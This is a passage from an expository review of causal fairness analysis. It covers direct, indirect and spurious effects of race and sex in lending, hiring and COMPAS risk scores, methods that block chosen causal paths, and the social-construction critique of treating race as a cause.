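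A spurious effect can be the largest part of a gap. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the gap is 35.2 points, of which 23.1 are spurious, 7.5 direct and 4.6 indirect. A reform that removed only the direct effect would leave a gap of 27.7 points. In another simulation, direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each cancel out, leaving a gap of less than 1 point.

*COMPAS*, a software tutorial named after Northpointe's scoring system, applies the decomposition to the Broward County data on reoffending. Changing from non-white to white lowers the risk of reoffending by an estimated 5.7 points (±0.5) through criminal record and current charge. A further 4.0 points (±0.9) are spurious and come from differences in age and sex between the racial groups. In the tutorial's example, a judge then allows the use of age but not sex. To apply that ruling, the analyst has to split the 4.0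 points between the two attributes.

### Can a spurious association be discriminatory?

Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires only well-educated applicants, in a society where education makes people less religious. In their simulation, the company hires all non-believers and no believers, and a rejected believer sues. Religion has no effect on hiring, either directly or through where applicants live, so the whole gap is spurious. Zhang and Bareinboim also stipulate that education is a legitimate criterion for the job, which gives the company a good defence.

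That defence depends on education being relevant to the work, and would fail if the company hired by zip code instead. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) argue in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* that a spurious path can be unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score. Suppose race and reoffending are associated because both are related to where people live. A statistic about reoffending may only describe that association, but an algorithm that receives or infers zip codes can use the association to give Black defendants higher scores.

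The company could reasonably answer a charge of direct discrimination by arguing that it treats nobody worse because of religion or any of its effects. That argument is weak against a charge of indirect discrimination, which can succeed against a neutral rule. For this reason, *Causal Fairness Analysis* interprets the American category of disparate impact as also covering spurious paths.

The better view is that a spurious path needs the same justification as a path through a mediator. Suppose a bank denies loans to two Black women because of their zip code. One lives there because landlords elsewhere rejected her because of race, and the other because landlords rejected her parents for the same reason. The bank treats both women identically, so it would be strange if only the first could object to the use of zip codes.

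### The same records with different arrows

Data can sometimes refute a graph. If a graph of university admissions has no arrow from sex to admission and no hidden common causes, men and women who apply to the same department should have equal chances, and the records can show whether they do.

The direction of an arrow is often harder to establish. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a high income, refuses everyone else and ignores addresses. Its files contain the following figures:

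| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share living in a redlined zip code | 60% | 20% |
| High income among those in a redlined zip code | 20% | 40% |
| High income among those elsewhere | 70% | 65% |
| High income overall, and so approved | 40% | 60% |

Race affects both zip code and income in this example, but it is unclear whether zip code affects income or income affects zip code. If living in a redlined area makes it harder to find a well-paid job, then race → zip code → income → loan is a path through a redlining attribute. Giving Black applicants the zip codes of white applicants would then raise their approval rate by 20 points, to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%, and the bank has discriminated indirectly. If income instead determines where people can afford to live, zip code does not affect the loan decision, so the effect is zero and the bank has not discriminated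 indirectly.

As with the Berkeley figures, no test of independence can distinguish the two graphs, because both connect race, zip code and income to one another. Data on timing would help, such as whether people moved before or after they changed jobs. Zip code and income probably influence each other over a lifetime. A graph without loops can represent that only with separate variables for earlier and later addresses and incomes, which few lenders record.

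This matters in practice, because researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether race affects Northpointe's scores. Nabi and Shpitser assumed that race can affect prior convictions and the score. They had no access to Northpointe's formula, so they fitted a model to its scores. They estimated that the direct effect of being Black instead of white multiplies the odds of being classed as a likely reoffender by 2.1, and called this severely discriminatory. Plečko and Bareinboim found that the direct, indirect and spurious pathways all raised the scores of non-white defendants. Rho and colleagues, however, concluded that race has no causal path to the score.

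Rho and colleagues built their graph with the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, which uses tests of independence and allows for hidden common causes. They then used background knowledge to decide what the tests could not determine. For example, they ruled out arrows between protected attributes and allowed hidden common causes wherever the test results permitted them. In the final graph, only hidden common causes connect race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero and the whole gap of 25.4 points between African-American defendants and everyone else is spurious.

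The three studies also define race and a high score differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. But they disagree over whether race affects the score largely because their graphs differ. The claim that race affects neither the score nor a person's criminal record is hard to accept, given the evidence that police and courts treat Black and white people differently. Rho and colleagues warn that another algorithm could produce a different graph.

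### How wide the bounds are

Rho and colleagues' main contribution is a method for calculating bounds when hidden common causes make an effect unidentifiable. It requires every recorded variable to have a finite number of values, so that a variable with a limited number of states can replace each hidden cause without losing any possible explanation of the data. A program repeatedly draws values for the hidden causes, along with rules that reproduce the records, and calculates the effects each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the intervals contained the true values.

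The table shows their intervals for a high Northpointe score, in percentage points. The direct effect is again for the reverse change, so it has to be subtracted when the parts are combined.

| Comparison | Direct effect, reversed | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants and all others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Defendants over 30 and under 30 | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
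| Men and women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

For age, the method establishes that treating older defendants as younger would directly raise their scores, but the increase could be as small as 3 points or as large as 45. The method can't determine whether the spurious effects of age and sex are positive or negative. The interval for the spurious effect of race is only 4 points wide because, in the graph, race has no effect on the score. The spurious effect therefore equals the observed gap, and the width reflects only uncertainty in estimating that gap.

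The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the graph, because Rho and colleagues used only one graph for each attribute. The method can combine several candidate graphs, which would usually widen the intervals. A 95% interval also excludes some explanations that fit the data. The starting probabilities assigned to the explanations partly determine which ones are excluded, and more data may not correct a poor choice of those probabilities.

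*Path-specific harm decomposition*, from September 2026, calculates bounds on a different quantity, the number of individuals a change harms along each path. It assumes that no hidden common causes remain among people with the same recorded background. Average effects are then identifiable, but the number of people harmed is not, because it depends on two outcomes for the same person. In the paper's example, a treatment harms nobody overall, but each path on its own harms half of the patients. Half lose through the direct path and recover through the indirect one, while the other half do the reverse.

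At the original loan bank, treating Black applicants as white would raise their approval rate from 34% to 45%. This direct effect is also a net figure, since some applicants might gain and others lose. Between 11% and 45% of Black applicants would change from refusal to approval, and comparing applicants with the same zip code and income lowers the upper limit to about 34%. So between a sixth and about half of the Black applicants whom the bank refused would have got the loan if it had treated them as white. This range is more useful than the average effect to people deciding whether to complain, because the average may not show how many of them have a case.

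Another response is to replace the unidentifiable effect with one that doesn't require two incomes for the same person. To calculate an interventional effect, we assign each applicant a value drawn at random from the other group, instead of the value she would have had. At the invented bank with the shared mediator, Black applicants would keep their incomes and receive zip codes drawn from those of white applicants. The bank would still approve the 40% with high incomes. Of the other 60%, three in five would draw a good zip code, so the approval rate would rise by 36 points. This figure is exact, but it describes zip codes assigned without regard to each applicant's income, so it doesn't estimate the original effect, which could be anywhere from 20 to 60 points.

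Rajamanickam estimated interventional effects from the New York mortgage data. The estimated direct effect of being Black on refusal is 1.9 points (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6), and the indirect effect through finances is 6.1 points (4.1 to 8.0). According to the paper, these estimates remain valid even if unrecorded factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both applicants' finances and the lender's decision, and the direct figure is a lower bound on the natural direct effect.

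The proof does not support the claim about unrecorded factors. It assumes that, among applicants with the same race, finances and recorded background, nothing else links their finances to the decision, but an unrecorded factor would create such a link. Suppose half of the applicants in each group have wealthy parents, and a bank approves only those applicants, whatever their race or income. All white applicants have high incomes, but Black applicants have high incomes only if their parents are wealthy. Neither race nor income affects the decision, so the true direct and indirect effects are zero. Among high earners, however, the bank approves every Black applicant and half of the white ones. The paper's formula would therefore give Black applicants a direct advantage of 50 percentage points and an indirect disadvantage of 50 percentage points.

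The New York intervals therefore measure sampling uncertainty but not the error from unrecorded wealth, which could be larger. The data also lack credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved applicants and from the lender's stated reasons for refusing the others. This means the scores, which are supposed to be a cause of the lender's decision, are partly derived from it.

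Rajamanickam also estimates that an unrecorded factor could explain away the direct effect if it were associated with both race and refusal by a risk ratio of 1.68, which Rajamanickam concedes is modest. The analysis treats the characteristics of an applicant's census tract as confounders, but Rajamanickam acknowledges that historical racial sorting could make them mediators. Reclassifying them would increase the indirect effect and reduce the direct effect, whose interval already extends down to 0.1 points.

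## Building decision rules that block chosen paths

Even when people agree on the graph and on which paths are wrongful, they still need a decision rule that blocks those paths and leaves the others open. Deleting the race column may not be enough, because a model can still learn a racial penalty through zip codes, as in the earlier example of a bank that trained a model on its officers' decisions. Deleting zip codes as well can fail, because other columns may carry their influence.

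### Why deleting columns is not enough

Kilbertus and colleagues demonstrate the problem with linear equations, which fit a lender that uses zip codes and credit scores:

- zip code = a × race + other causes
- credit score = b × race + c × zip code + other causes
- rule = w × zip code + v × credit score

The bank chooses the weights w and v. To find the total influence of zip code on the rule, one sets the zip code by intervention and substitutes the second equation into the third:

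rule = (w + v × c) × zip code + v × (b × race + other causes)

Zip code has no overall effect if w = −v × c. A bank that deletes zip codes sets w to zero, which leaves an effect of v × c, so deletion is enough only if zip code affects none of the remaining features. In the earlier example, living in a redlined zip code lowers credit scores by 30 points, and the bank has to know the zip code to add those points back.

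The bank also needs race to estimate c. Suppose race lowers Black applicants' credit scores by another 20 points through other paths, and 60% of Black and 20% of white applicants live in redlined zip codes. If the groups are the same size, average scores are about 38 points lower in redlined zip codes than in others, because a larger share of applicants there are Black. Adding 38 points would overcorrect. Comparing applicants of the same race gives the right figure of 30.

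Sometimes the rule has to use race. Suppose the bank accepts the influence of race only through income, and credit scores depend on both race and income. Without race as an input, the bank can't cancel the direct influence of race on credit scores, so it has to ignore the scores and lose the information about income that it was allowed to use.

### Rewriting past decisions

Zhang and colleagues repair the data before anyone trains a model on them. Their method has four steps:

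1. Keep the graph and the probabilities of every attribute except the decision.
2. Treat the chance of approval for each combination of attributes as an unknown.
3. Choose these chances so that the direct and indirect effects are at most τ in both directions, and the sum of (new probability − old probability)² over all possible records is as small as possible.
4. Generate new records from the adjusted probabilities and train the model on them.

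The third step is a quadratic programming problem, because the effects are linear in the unknown probabilities and the distance is quadratic. Standard software can therefore find the best solution.

The original loan bank shows what the method can do. With equal numbers of Black and white applicants, zip code as the redlining attribute and a threshold of 5 points, the solution is:

| Applicant's situation | Black applicants, before and after | White applicants, before and after |
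|---|---|---|
| Low income, redlined zip code | 10% → 13% | 25% → 12% |
| Low income, other zip code | 30% → 26% | 35% → 34% |
| High income, redlined zip code | 50% → 54% | 65% → 61% |
| High income, other zip code | 70% → 65% | 75% → 75% |
| All | 34% → 34% | 57% → 55% |

Both effects fall to exactly 5 points, so the repaired file passes. Yet Black applicants are hardly more likely to get a loan, and the gap between the groups shrinks only from 23 points to 21. The largest change is a cut in approvals for white applicants with low incomes in redlined zip codes. They make up 4% of all applicants, so changing their decisions adds little to the squared distance. But 36% of Black applicants also have low incomes and are in redlined zip codes, so that row has a large weight in the direct effect.

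The method reduces the joint effect of the two paths judged discriminatory only from 15 points to about 13, because it limits each path's effect separately. A third limit, on the joint effect, would be just as easy to compute, and anyone using the method should add it.

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues repaired part of the Adult census data, trained models on it and tested them on records left unchanged. With a support vector machine, a standard classifier, the indirect effect of sex through marital status was 4.1 points in the predictions, and accuracy was 80.5%. They also tested a 2015 method by Michael Feldman and colleagues that alters the other attributes until they no longer reveal sex. It reduced the indirect effect to 5.0 points in the training data, but the effect in the predictions was 16.7 points, with 81.5% accuracy, probably because the model was trained on altered attributes but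 applied to unaltered ones. Two methods by Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders left indirect effects of 27.1 and 19.2 points, with accuracies of about 77%.

About 76% of the people in the Adult data have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. Accuracies of 80.5% and 81.5% are only about 4.5 and 5.5 points above that baseline, so the one-point difference between them is about a fifth of the improvement over it.

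### Limiting the effect while fitting a model

Nabi and Shpitser object that a table with an entry for every combination of attributes soon becomes unmanageable. Ten attributes with two values each already have 1,024 combinations. They use statistical models instead, and build the limit into the fitting:

1. Choose models for the outcome and, where necessary, for the mediators.
2. Express the forbidden effect in terms of the models' parameters.
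3. Find the parameters that make the observed data most probable, subject to the effect staying within chosen bounds.

The fitted models describe a "fair world" that is as close as possible to the data. In a linear regression, the direct effect of race is the coefficient on race, so setting the effect to zero is the same as dropping race. In other models, setting the effect to zero and dropping race can give different results.

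Nabi and Shpitser tested the method on the Broward County records, predicting whether Black and white defendants would reoffend. They allowed race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. Their model combined many small decision trees. Without a limit on the direct effect, changing race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. They then required this odds ratio to stay between 0.95 and 1.05, and the fitting procedure discarded every version of the model that fell outside that range. This lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping race from the model lowered it to 64.0%.

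The model with almost no direct effect of race does better than the one without race, possibly because the limit applies only to the average effect. The model can still use race if doing so raises the predicted risk of some Black defendants and lowers it for others. An individual defendant therefore has no guarantee that race did not affect their prediction.

Nabi and Shpitser's other result from these records, the odds ratio of 2.1 for Northpointe's commercial score, needs more caution. Neither Northpointe's model nor the stand-in that Nabi and Shpitser fitted to its scores takes race as an input. The stand-in uses only prior convictions, age and sex. Race therefore has no direct effect on either model's output, so the 2.1 must measure something else.

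The researchers calculated the figure in a broader model that had to agree with the stand-in only after averaging over race. Suppose the stand-in gives everyone with a certain age and record a 50% chance of a high score. If there are equal numbers of Black and white defendants, the broader model could give both groups a 50% chance, but it could also give Black defendants 59% and white defendants 41%, an odds ratio of about 2.1. Like other direct effects estimated from incomplete records, the figure probably includes the influence of missing variables, such as the family history and social status that Northpointe used and the researchers lacked. Such a figure would be a reason to investigate the score, but it does not establish that the score is "severely discriminatory" along the direct path.

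### People who apply later

A model that is fair under an adjusted distribution is still applied to people from the unadjusted one. Suppose a bank wants to reduce the effect of race through zip code from 8 points to 5. The fitting procedure could leave the penalty for a redlined zip code unchanged and instead shrink the modeled difference between the groups' shares of residents in redlined zip codes from 40 percentage points to 25. The effect would then be 5 points in the model but still 8 points among the bank's customers.

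Nabi and Shpitser avoid this by using only those facts about a new person whose distribution is the same in both worlds, and averaging over the rest. In the Adult data, they forbade the direct effect of sex and every effect through marital status. The constrained model could then predict income using only a person's sex, age and nationality, and not their actual education, occupation or working hours. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, which is worse than predicting a low income for everyone.

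They also argue that Zhang and colleagues' method can't guarantee anything about new applicants, because it repairs old data and leaves new records alone. This criticism is mostly mistaken. The method changes how decisions depend on the attributes, not the attributes themselves, so new applicants resemble those in the repaired file. The 4.1-point effect on unchanged test records supports this. But the guarantee lapses if the applicant population changes, for instance because segregation increases.

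### Correcting the mediators

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) remove only the part of a mediator that came through a forbidden path, instead of ignoring the whole mediator. They aim to keep the information about individuals that Nabi and Shpitser discard.

Suppose a bank uses a neighbourhood rating and income. It forbids the direct effect of race and every path through the rating, but allows race to affect income in other ways. According to its model, being Black lowers an applicant's rating by 10 points, and each rating point adds $300 to income. A Black applicant has a rating of 45 and an income of $42,000. The correction works as follows:

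1. Work out how far her rating and income differ from what the model predicts for her. These differences represent everything individual about her and stay fixed.
2. Recalculate her rating as if she were white, which gives 55.
3. Recalculate her income with her own race but the corrected rating, which gives $45,000.
4. Calculate her score from the corrected values, and treat her as white on the direct path.

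Another Black applicant with a rating of 50 would receive a corrected rating of 60, so the correction preserves the difference between the two women, which averaging over ratings would have removed.

In a linear model, the new rule's prediction is the ordinary prediction minus the forbidden effect, so every Black applicant receives the same adjustment. The adjustment gives race a direct effect on the new prediction, opposite to its effect through the rating. The two effects cancel out, but Zhang and colleagues test them separately and would find direct discrimination against white applicants if the adjustment were large enough. The law may or may not allow a lender to use race to make this correction.

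In more complex models, the individual differences can't be calculated exactly, so Chiappa and Gillam use a neural network to estimate them as hidden variables. If the model is wrong, these variables can contain information about the protected attribute and reintroduce the forbidden effect. They therefore add a penalty during training to make the variables' distributions more similar for men and women.

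On the Adult data, with the same attributes and forbidden paths as Nabi and Shpitser, the corrected predictions were 80.2% accurate after 8,000 training steps, compared with 82.9% for uncorrected ones. With more training, the hidden variables contained less information about sex, but accuracy fell to 74.0% by 20,000 steps. These accuracy figures do not measure how much of the forbidden effect remained.

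In another test, Chiappa and Gillam added a bias in favour of men to the Berkeley admissions data. A model using both sex and department was 71.6% accurate, and one using only department was 67.9% accurate. With their correction, accuracy was 67.1%, close to that of the department-only model, so the correction lost little legitimate information. On a small set of German credit records, the correction barely reduced accuracy.

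*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) suggests a simpler alternative, which is to estimate hidden traits only from variables known to be fair and build the predictor on those traits. This avoids correcting suspect variables, but it depends on having enough fair ones.

### What each path costs

Lower accuracy matters only if the records contain what the decision-maker ought to predict, such as repayment or illness. If the records are past discriminatory decisions, a model repaired to stop copying them will match them less often, as intended.

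Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure this loss of accuracy for each path. They look for the most accurate predictor that meets the conditions of their business-necessity test: forbidden effects must be zero, and permitted effects must match those on the real outcome. They train a neural network with a penalty for violating these conditions, and a program then checks on held-out data whether the network meets them. The program increases the penalty if the network fails and tries a smaller one if it passes, to avoid giving up more accuracy than necessary.

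How much prediction error increases when a predictor has to block a path depends on which paths are already blocked. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average the increase over all six orders of removing the direct, indirect and spurious effects.

Removing indirect effects can discard an especially large amount of useful information. In a linear model with one mediator, a predictor with no direct or indirect effect cannot use the mediator. If the mediator is education, the predictor cannot use differences in education between the sexes or within each sex. Chiappa and Gillam's correction would keep the differences within each sex, but only by allowing a direct effect that offsets the indirect one.

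Plečko and Bareinboim found this pattern in 2018 US census data on salaries, where removing the indirect effect of sex increased the error most. Removing the direct effect reduced the gap between men and women the most per unit of added error. In the Broward County data, they measured accuracy by how well a model ranks people who reoffend above people who don't. Removing the indirect effect of race lowered accuracy by about 12% and reduced the racial gap by 5 percentage points. Removing the spurious effect lowered accuracy by about 6% and reduced the gap by 3 points. Removing the direct effect barely lowered accuracy, because race had little direct influence on recorded reoffending.

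Some researchers conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. This is expected, because the best predictor under a restriction can't be more accurate than the best predictor without it on the same data. The size of the accuracy loss from blocking each path is more useful, because a lender can use it to see which paths it can block with little loss.

### From a score to a decision

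A fair score can still lead to an unfair decision. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A model trained on these decisions gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

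A cut-off can also remove an effect. If the bank approved every applicant whose chance was at least 50%, it would approve everyone with a high income and nobody else, so race and zip code would affect its decisions only through income.

Plečko and Bareinboim divide the effect along each path into a part inherited from the score and a part that the cut-off adds. They tested this on records from an intensive care unit in Boston. In their scenario, doctors keep patients in the most acute unit if their predicted risk of dying or staying longer than ten days is in the top half. Along the direct path, Black patients were less likely than white patients to be kept there, and the cut-off made this difference larger. The indirect and spurious effects were in the opposite direction, so an auditor who checked only the overall gap could miss the direct effect. Checking only the risk scores would miss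 what the cut-off added.

### Policies that everyone could improve on

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise the more fundamental objection that decision rules that satisfy causal definitions of fairness are usually worse than some other available rule, even by the standards of people who care about diversity.

In the main example, a college chooses from 100,000 simulated applicants and sees only their race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college forbids the path from race through opportunities directly to test scores, because it may reflect access to coaching, but allows the path through preparation. The people judging the policy all want more graduates but differ in how much weight they give to admitting more students from a disadvantaged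 group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if they all prefer another policy that admits no more students.

The fair policy in this example is a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues require that changing race along the forbidden path leave the average chance of admission unchanged among applicants with the same race and score. Suppose the college admits 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers. If a high scorer's race had been different along that path, she might have had a 70% chance of a high score and a 30% chance of a low one. Her chance of admission would then have been 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% rather than 80%, which violates the condition. A weighted average of the admission chances can equal the highest of them only if they are all the same, so the college must ignore scores. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it could admit people by age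 but still not by score.

Their more general theorem shows that fair policies are dominated in almost every possible population. An efficient policy sets a separate cut-off for each racial group and admits everyone above it. With two groups, the number of places and one fairness condition are enough to fix both cut-offs. If the policy also has to be fair within a second subgroup, such as older applicants, it could meet that extra condition only by coincidence.

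Both results have limits, some of which Nilforoshan and colleagues point out. The lottery result fails if changing race would shift everyone's score by the same amount, since cut-offs that differ by that amount would then be fair. It also does not apply to definitions that average over people with different records, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, although Nilforoshan and colleagues expect policies that satisfy those definitions to be dominated in most cases too. The general theorem requires exact fairness in at least two subgroups, so it does not directly cover Zhang and colleagues' definition, which averages over a whole group and allows effects up to a threshold.

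Plečko and Bareinboim accept that causal constraints reduce the benefits of a policy, so they measure the loss for each path to let people weigh it against the reduction in discrimination. Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead choose the policy with the best expected consequences and count diversity among the benefits. Their approach also requires causal reasoning, but about how admission affects students rather than how race affects admission. They acknowledge that estimating those consequences and agreeing on their value would be difficult.

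A stronger reply is that "everyone" in the theorem includes only people who judge a policy by its graduates and its diversity. It leaves out anyone who thinks it wrong to reject an applicant because of her race, whatever the totals, and such a person need not prefer the dominating policy. That policy may also use different cut-offs for different races, which is a direct effect of race and may be unlawful. Still, the lottery is a good reason not to demand exact fairness for every combination of race and score, because few people who object to biased tests want a college to ignore academic ability.

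## Can race or sex be a cause separate from its effects?

Every method described so far changes someone's race while keeping at least some of her other characteristics fixed. In the loan example, the bank treats a Black applicant as white, but her zip code stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong because it reduces race to skin colour and other outward signs. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to causal graphs. If they are right, a graph with an arrow from race to zip code may be wrong in a way that better data cannot fix.

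### The résumé experiment

Both sides test their views on an experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They sent employers fictional résumés and randomly gave each one a Black-sounding or a white-sounding name, so the two groups had similar qualifications. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) report in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. A better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than it helped those with Black-sounding names.

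Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, explains that to choose names, Bertrand and Mullainathan started from the racial distribution of names on birth certificates and then surveyed people about which race they associated with each name. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names, because respondents did not perceive them as African-American.

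The result is widely accepted as evidence of racial discrimination. But the researchers changed only names, and the applicants did not exist, so they had no race. An account of race as a cause has to explain why the experiment is evidence about race.

### The argument from social construction

Mossé and colleagues set out the case against causal models as an argument with three premises and a conclusion. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

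1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if others treat her worse and her race is the cause.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is possible to change race without directly changing the other variables in the model.
3. Race is socially constructed, partly out of things like neighbourhood, schooling and names, so it is impossible to change race without changing them.
4. Therefore, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

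The first premise is close to common sense. If an employer would have rejected an applicant whatever her race, her complaint of racial discrimination looks weak. *Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) argues that explaining racial discrimination requires assuming that race is a cause. American courts often ask whether the outcome would have been different but for the person's race.

The second premise, modularity, is that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism, which can be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this with the Berkeley admissions. One equation gives an applicant's department as a function of sex, and another gives the admission decision as a function of sex and department. To calculate the natural direct effect, one changes sex in the second equation but not in the first. The loan calculations use one race for the bank's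 decision and another for the zip code, so they rely on the same assumption.

In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland argued that race can't be a cause because no experimenter can change a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann considers this a practical difficulty, which researchers can avoid by changing what an employer or police officer sees. Weinberger adds that an ethics board would never let researchers force people to smoke, yet it is clear what such an experiment would involve. The newer argument depends on the third premise, which concerns what race is.

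Social constructivists hold that racial categories come from history and not from biology. According to Kohler-Hausmann, slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregated housing and schools gave certain physical features their social importance. This leaves open what a person's race consists of today. Mossé and colleagues distinguish two views:

- On the "thin" view, a person's race consists only of appearance and ancestry, although society made these features important.
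- On the "thick" view, it also includes social facts. One philosopher, Taylor, includes the employment, insurance and housing conditions that are statistically associated with a person's appearance and ancestry.

The argument needs the thick view. On the thin view, a zip code is separate from race, and an arrow can connect them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend something like the thick view by comparing race and sex with religion. They argue that attending Mass and believing in the Pope's infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of being Catholic. The relation is constitutive, like that between water and its hydrogen and oxygen atoms. A graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" would imply that every Catholic could start attending Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what it means to be Catholic.

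They make the same claim about sex and the choice of department at Berkeley. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate the subject with men. In their view, these facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. They therefore think it is confused to remove the arrow from sex to department in a causal graph while leaving the meaning of sex unchanged.

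They also argue that discrimination would not be a special kind of wrong if race and sex were mere physical traits. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unfair, but it is unlike racism because earlobes have no wider social significance. If people with attached earlobes also faced worse treatment in schools and careers, rejecting them would be discrimination in the relevant sense.

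For this reason, Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an act, as "cruel" does. In her view, measuring the effect of race could never be enough to detect discrimination, because one would also need an account of the social practices that make up race and a moral theory of how to treat people in light of them.

The earlobe example is good evidence that discrimination is wrong partly because of its social context, but it does not establish that the context is part of the trait. Someone who holds the thin view can say that earlobes began to matter morally because of their new effects on people's lives.

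### What would happen to redlining attributes

If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of being Black, race does not cause a person's zip code, so the path race → zip code → loan does not exist. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) concludes that the distinction between direct and indirect effects of race is ambiguous without a theory of what race is.

In the loan bank example, if zip code is part of race, changing an applicant's race means changing both her zip code and how the bank treats her. The separate direct and zip code effects then merge into a single direct effect of 15 percentage points, which is the same size from either baseline.

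If employment and income are also part of race, the whole 23-point gap becomes a direct effect, and no explainable path remains. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not think that every decision that responds to race in this broad sense is wrongful. The bank could still defend its use of income, but it would need a moral argument rather than the claim that income lies on a different path.

The change would also affect models that never receive race as an input. In the earlier example of a bank that trained a model on its officers' decisions, the 3-point effect of the zip code path would count as a direct effect, and deleting the race column would no longer guarantee that the direct effect is zero.

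Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) discusses whether counting both direct and indirect effects would bring causal definitions closer to the constructivist view. At the loan bank it would, because the direct arrow and the zip code path together also have an effect of 15 points. Whether an effect is labeled direct or indirect still matters wherever the law treats the two kinds of discrimination differently.

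Someone who holds the thick view can still calculate the separate effects, because the bank's files include Black applicants who live outside the redlined zip code and white applicants who live in it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals vary in this way, just as a Catholic can stop going to Mass. They object that the meaning of the category would change if the general pattern changed.

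This objection is much stronger against predictions about large reforms than against an audit of one bank. If every Black family in a city moved to the areas where white families live, loan officers might come to think about race differently, and the 11-point direct effect measured today would no longer predict their decisions well. Changing the race or zip code on a single application would not change how they think about race. Mossé and colleagues make a similar point about the résumé experiment. Sending employers a flood of applications from people called Jamal could change what the name suggests to them, but researchers can safely ignore this possibility in a small experiment.

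### Perceived race

One reply to the argument is that the cause need not be the applicant's own race. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the effect of perceived race, starting from the moment the decision-maker first perceives it. This fits the résumé experiment well, because the employers perceived race even though the applicants were fictitious and had none.

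The proposal works less well for redlining. A loan officer's perception of an applicant's race cannot have caused her to live where she does, because she lived there before she applied. If perceived race replaces race on the graph, the arrow to zip code disappears, and so does the effect along that path. Weinberger raises this problem for job qualifications, which the current employer's perceptions cannot have caused either. A researcher could add the perceptions of earlier landlords and lenders, but the graph would then need many variables for race instead of one.

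Weinberger also objects that the proposal requires irrelevant details. The résumé experiment is informative even if nobody knows how many people read each application or when they noticed the name.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) ask what perceiving race involves. If it involves perceiving only skin colour or ancestry, an experimenter can change perceived race and hold every other perception fixed. But they cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records, and another in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if the person pushing was Black.

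They illustrate the problem with an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. If the woman wears a pointed hat and has warts on her nose, the viewers see a witch casting a spell. Otherwise, they see a woman talking to herself. The woman's movements are the same in both cases, but changing her appearance also changes what the viewers think she is doing.

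Neighbourhoods can have the same effect. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black man and a white man, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location surprising only for the white man. Matching the two men on location can therefore make them differ in how unusual their location seems.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use this example to criticize a 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at similar rates if they had similar arrest charges and records. Gaebler and colleagues concluded that perceived race had a limited effect on the decision to charge. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this is evidence against discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat such suspects alike. Suppose the police arrest Black residents twice as often as white residents for the same behaviour.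 Two previous arrests would then usually indicate less wrongdoing by a Black suspect than by a white one. A prosecutor who ignored this could treat Black suspects unfairly even if the measured effect of race was zero.

The same reasoning applies to the interaction between race and zip code at the loan bank. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the word "interaction" is misleading because it suggests that race and other features have separate meanings before they combine. They compare this to reading a word, where nobody would say that one letter interacts with the others.

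That may better describe how a loan officer thinks, but the bank's approval rates are just as informative. White applicants are approved more often in all four combinations of zip code and income, so an auditor can detect unequal treatment without knowing how the officers interpret a zip code. The criticism is most useful when an auditor finds no effect and might conclude that there is no discrimination.

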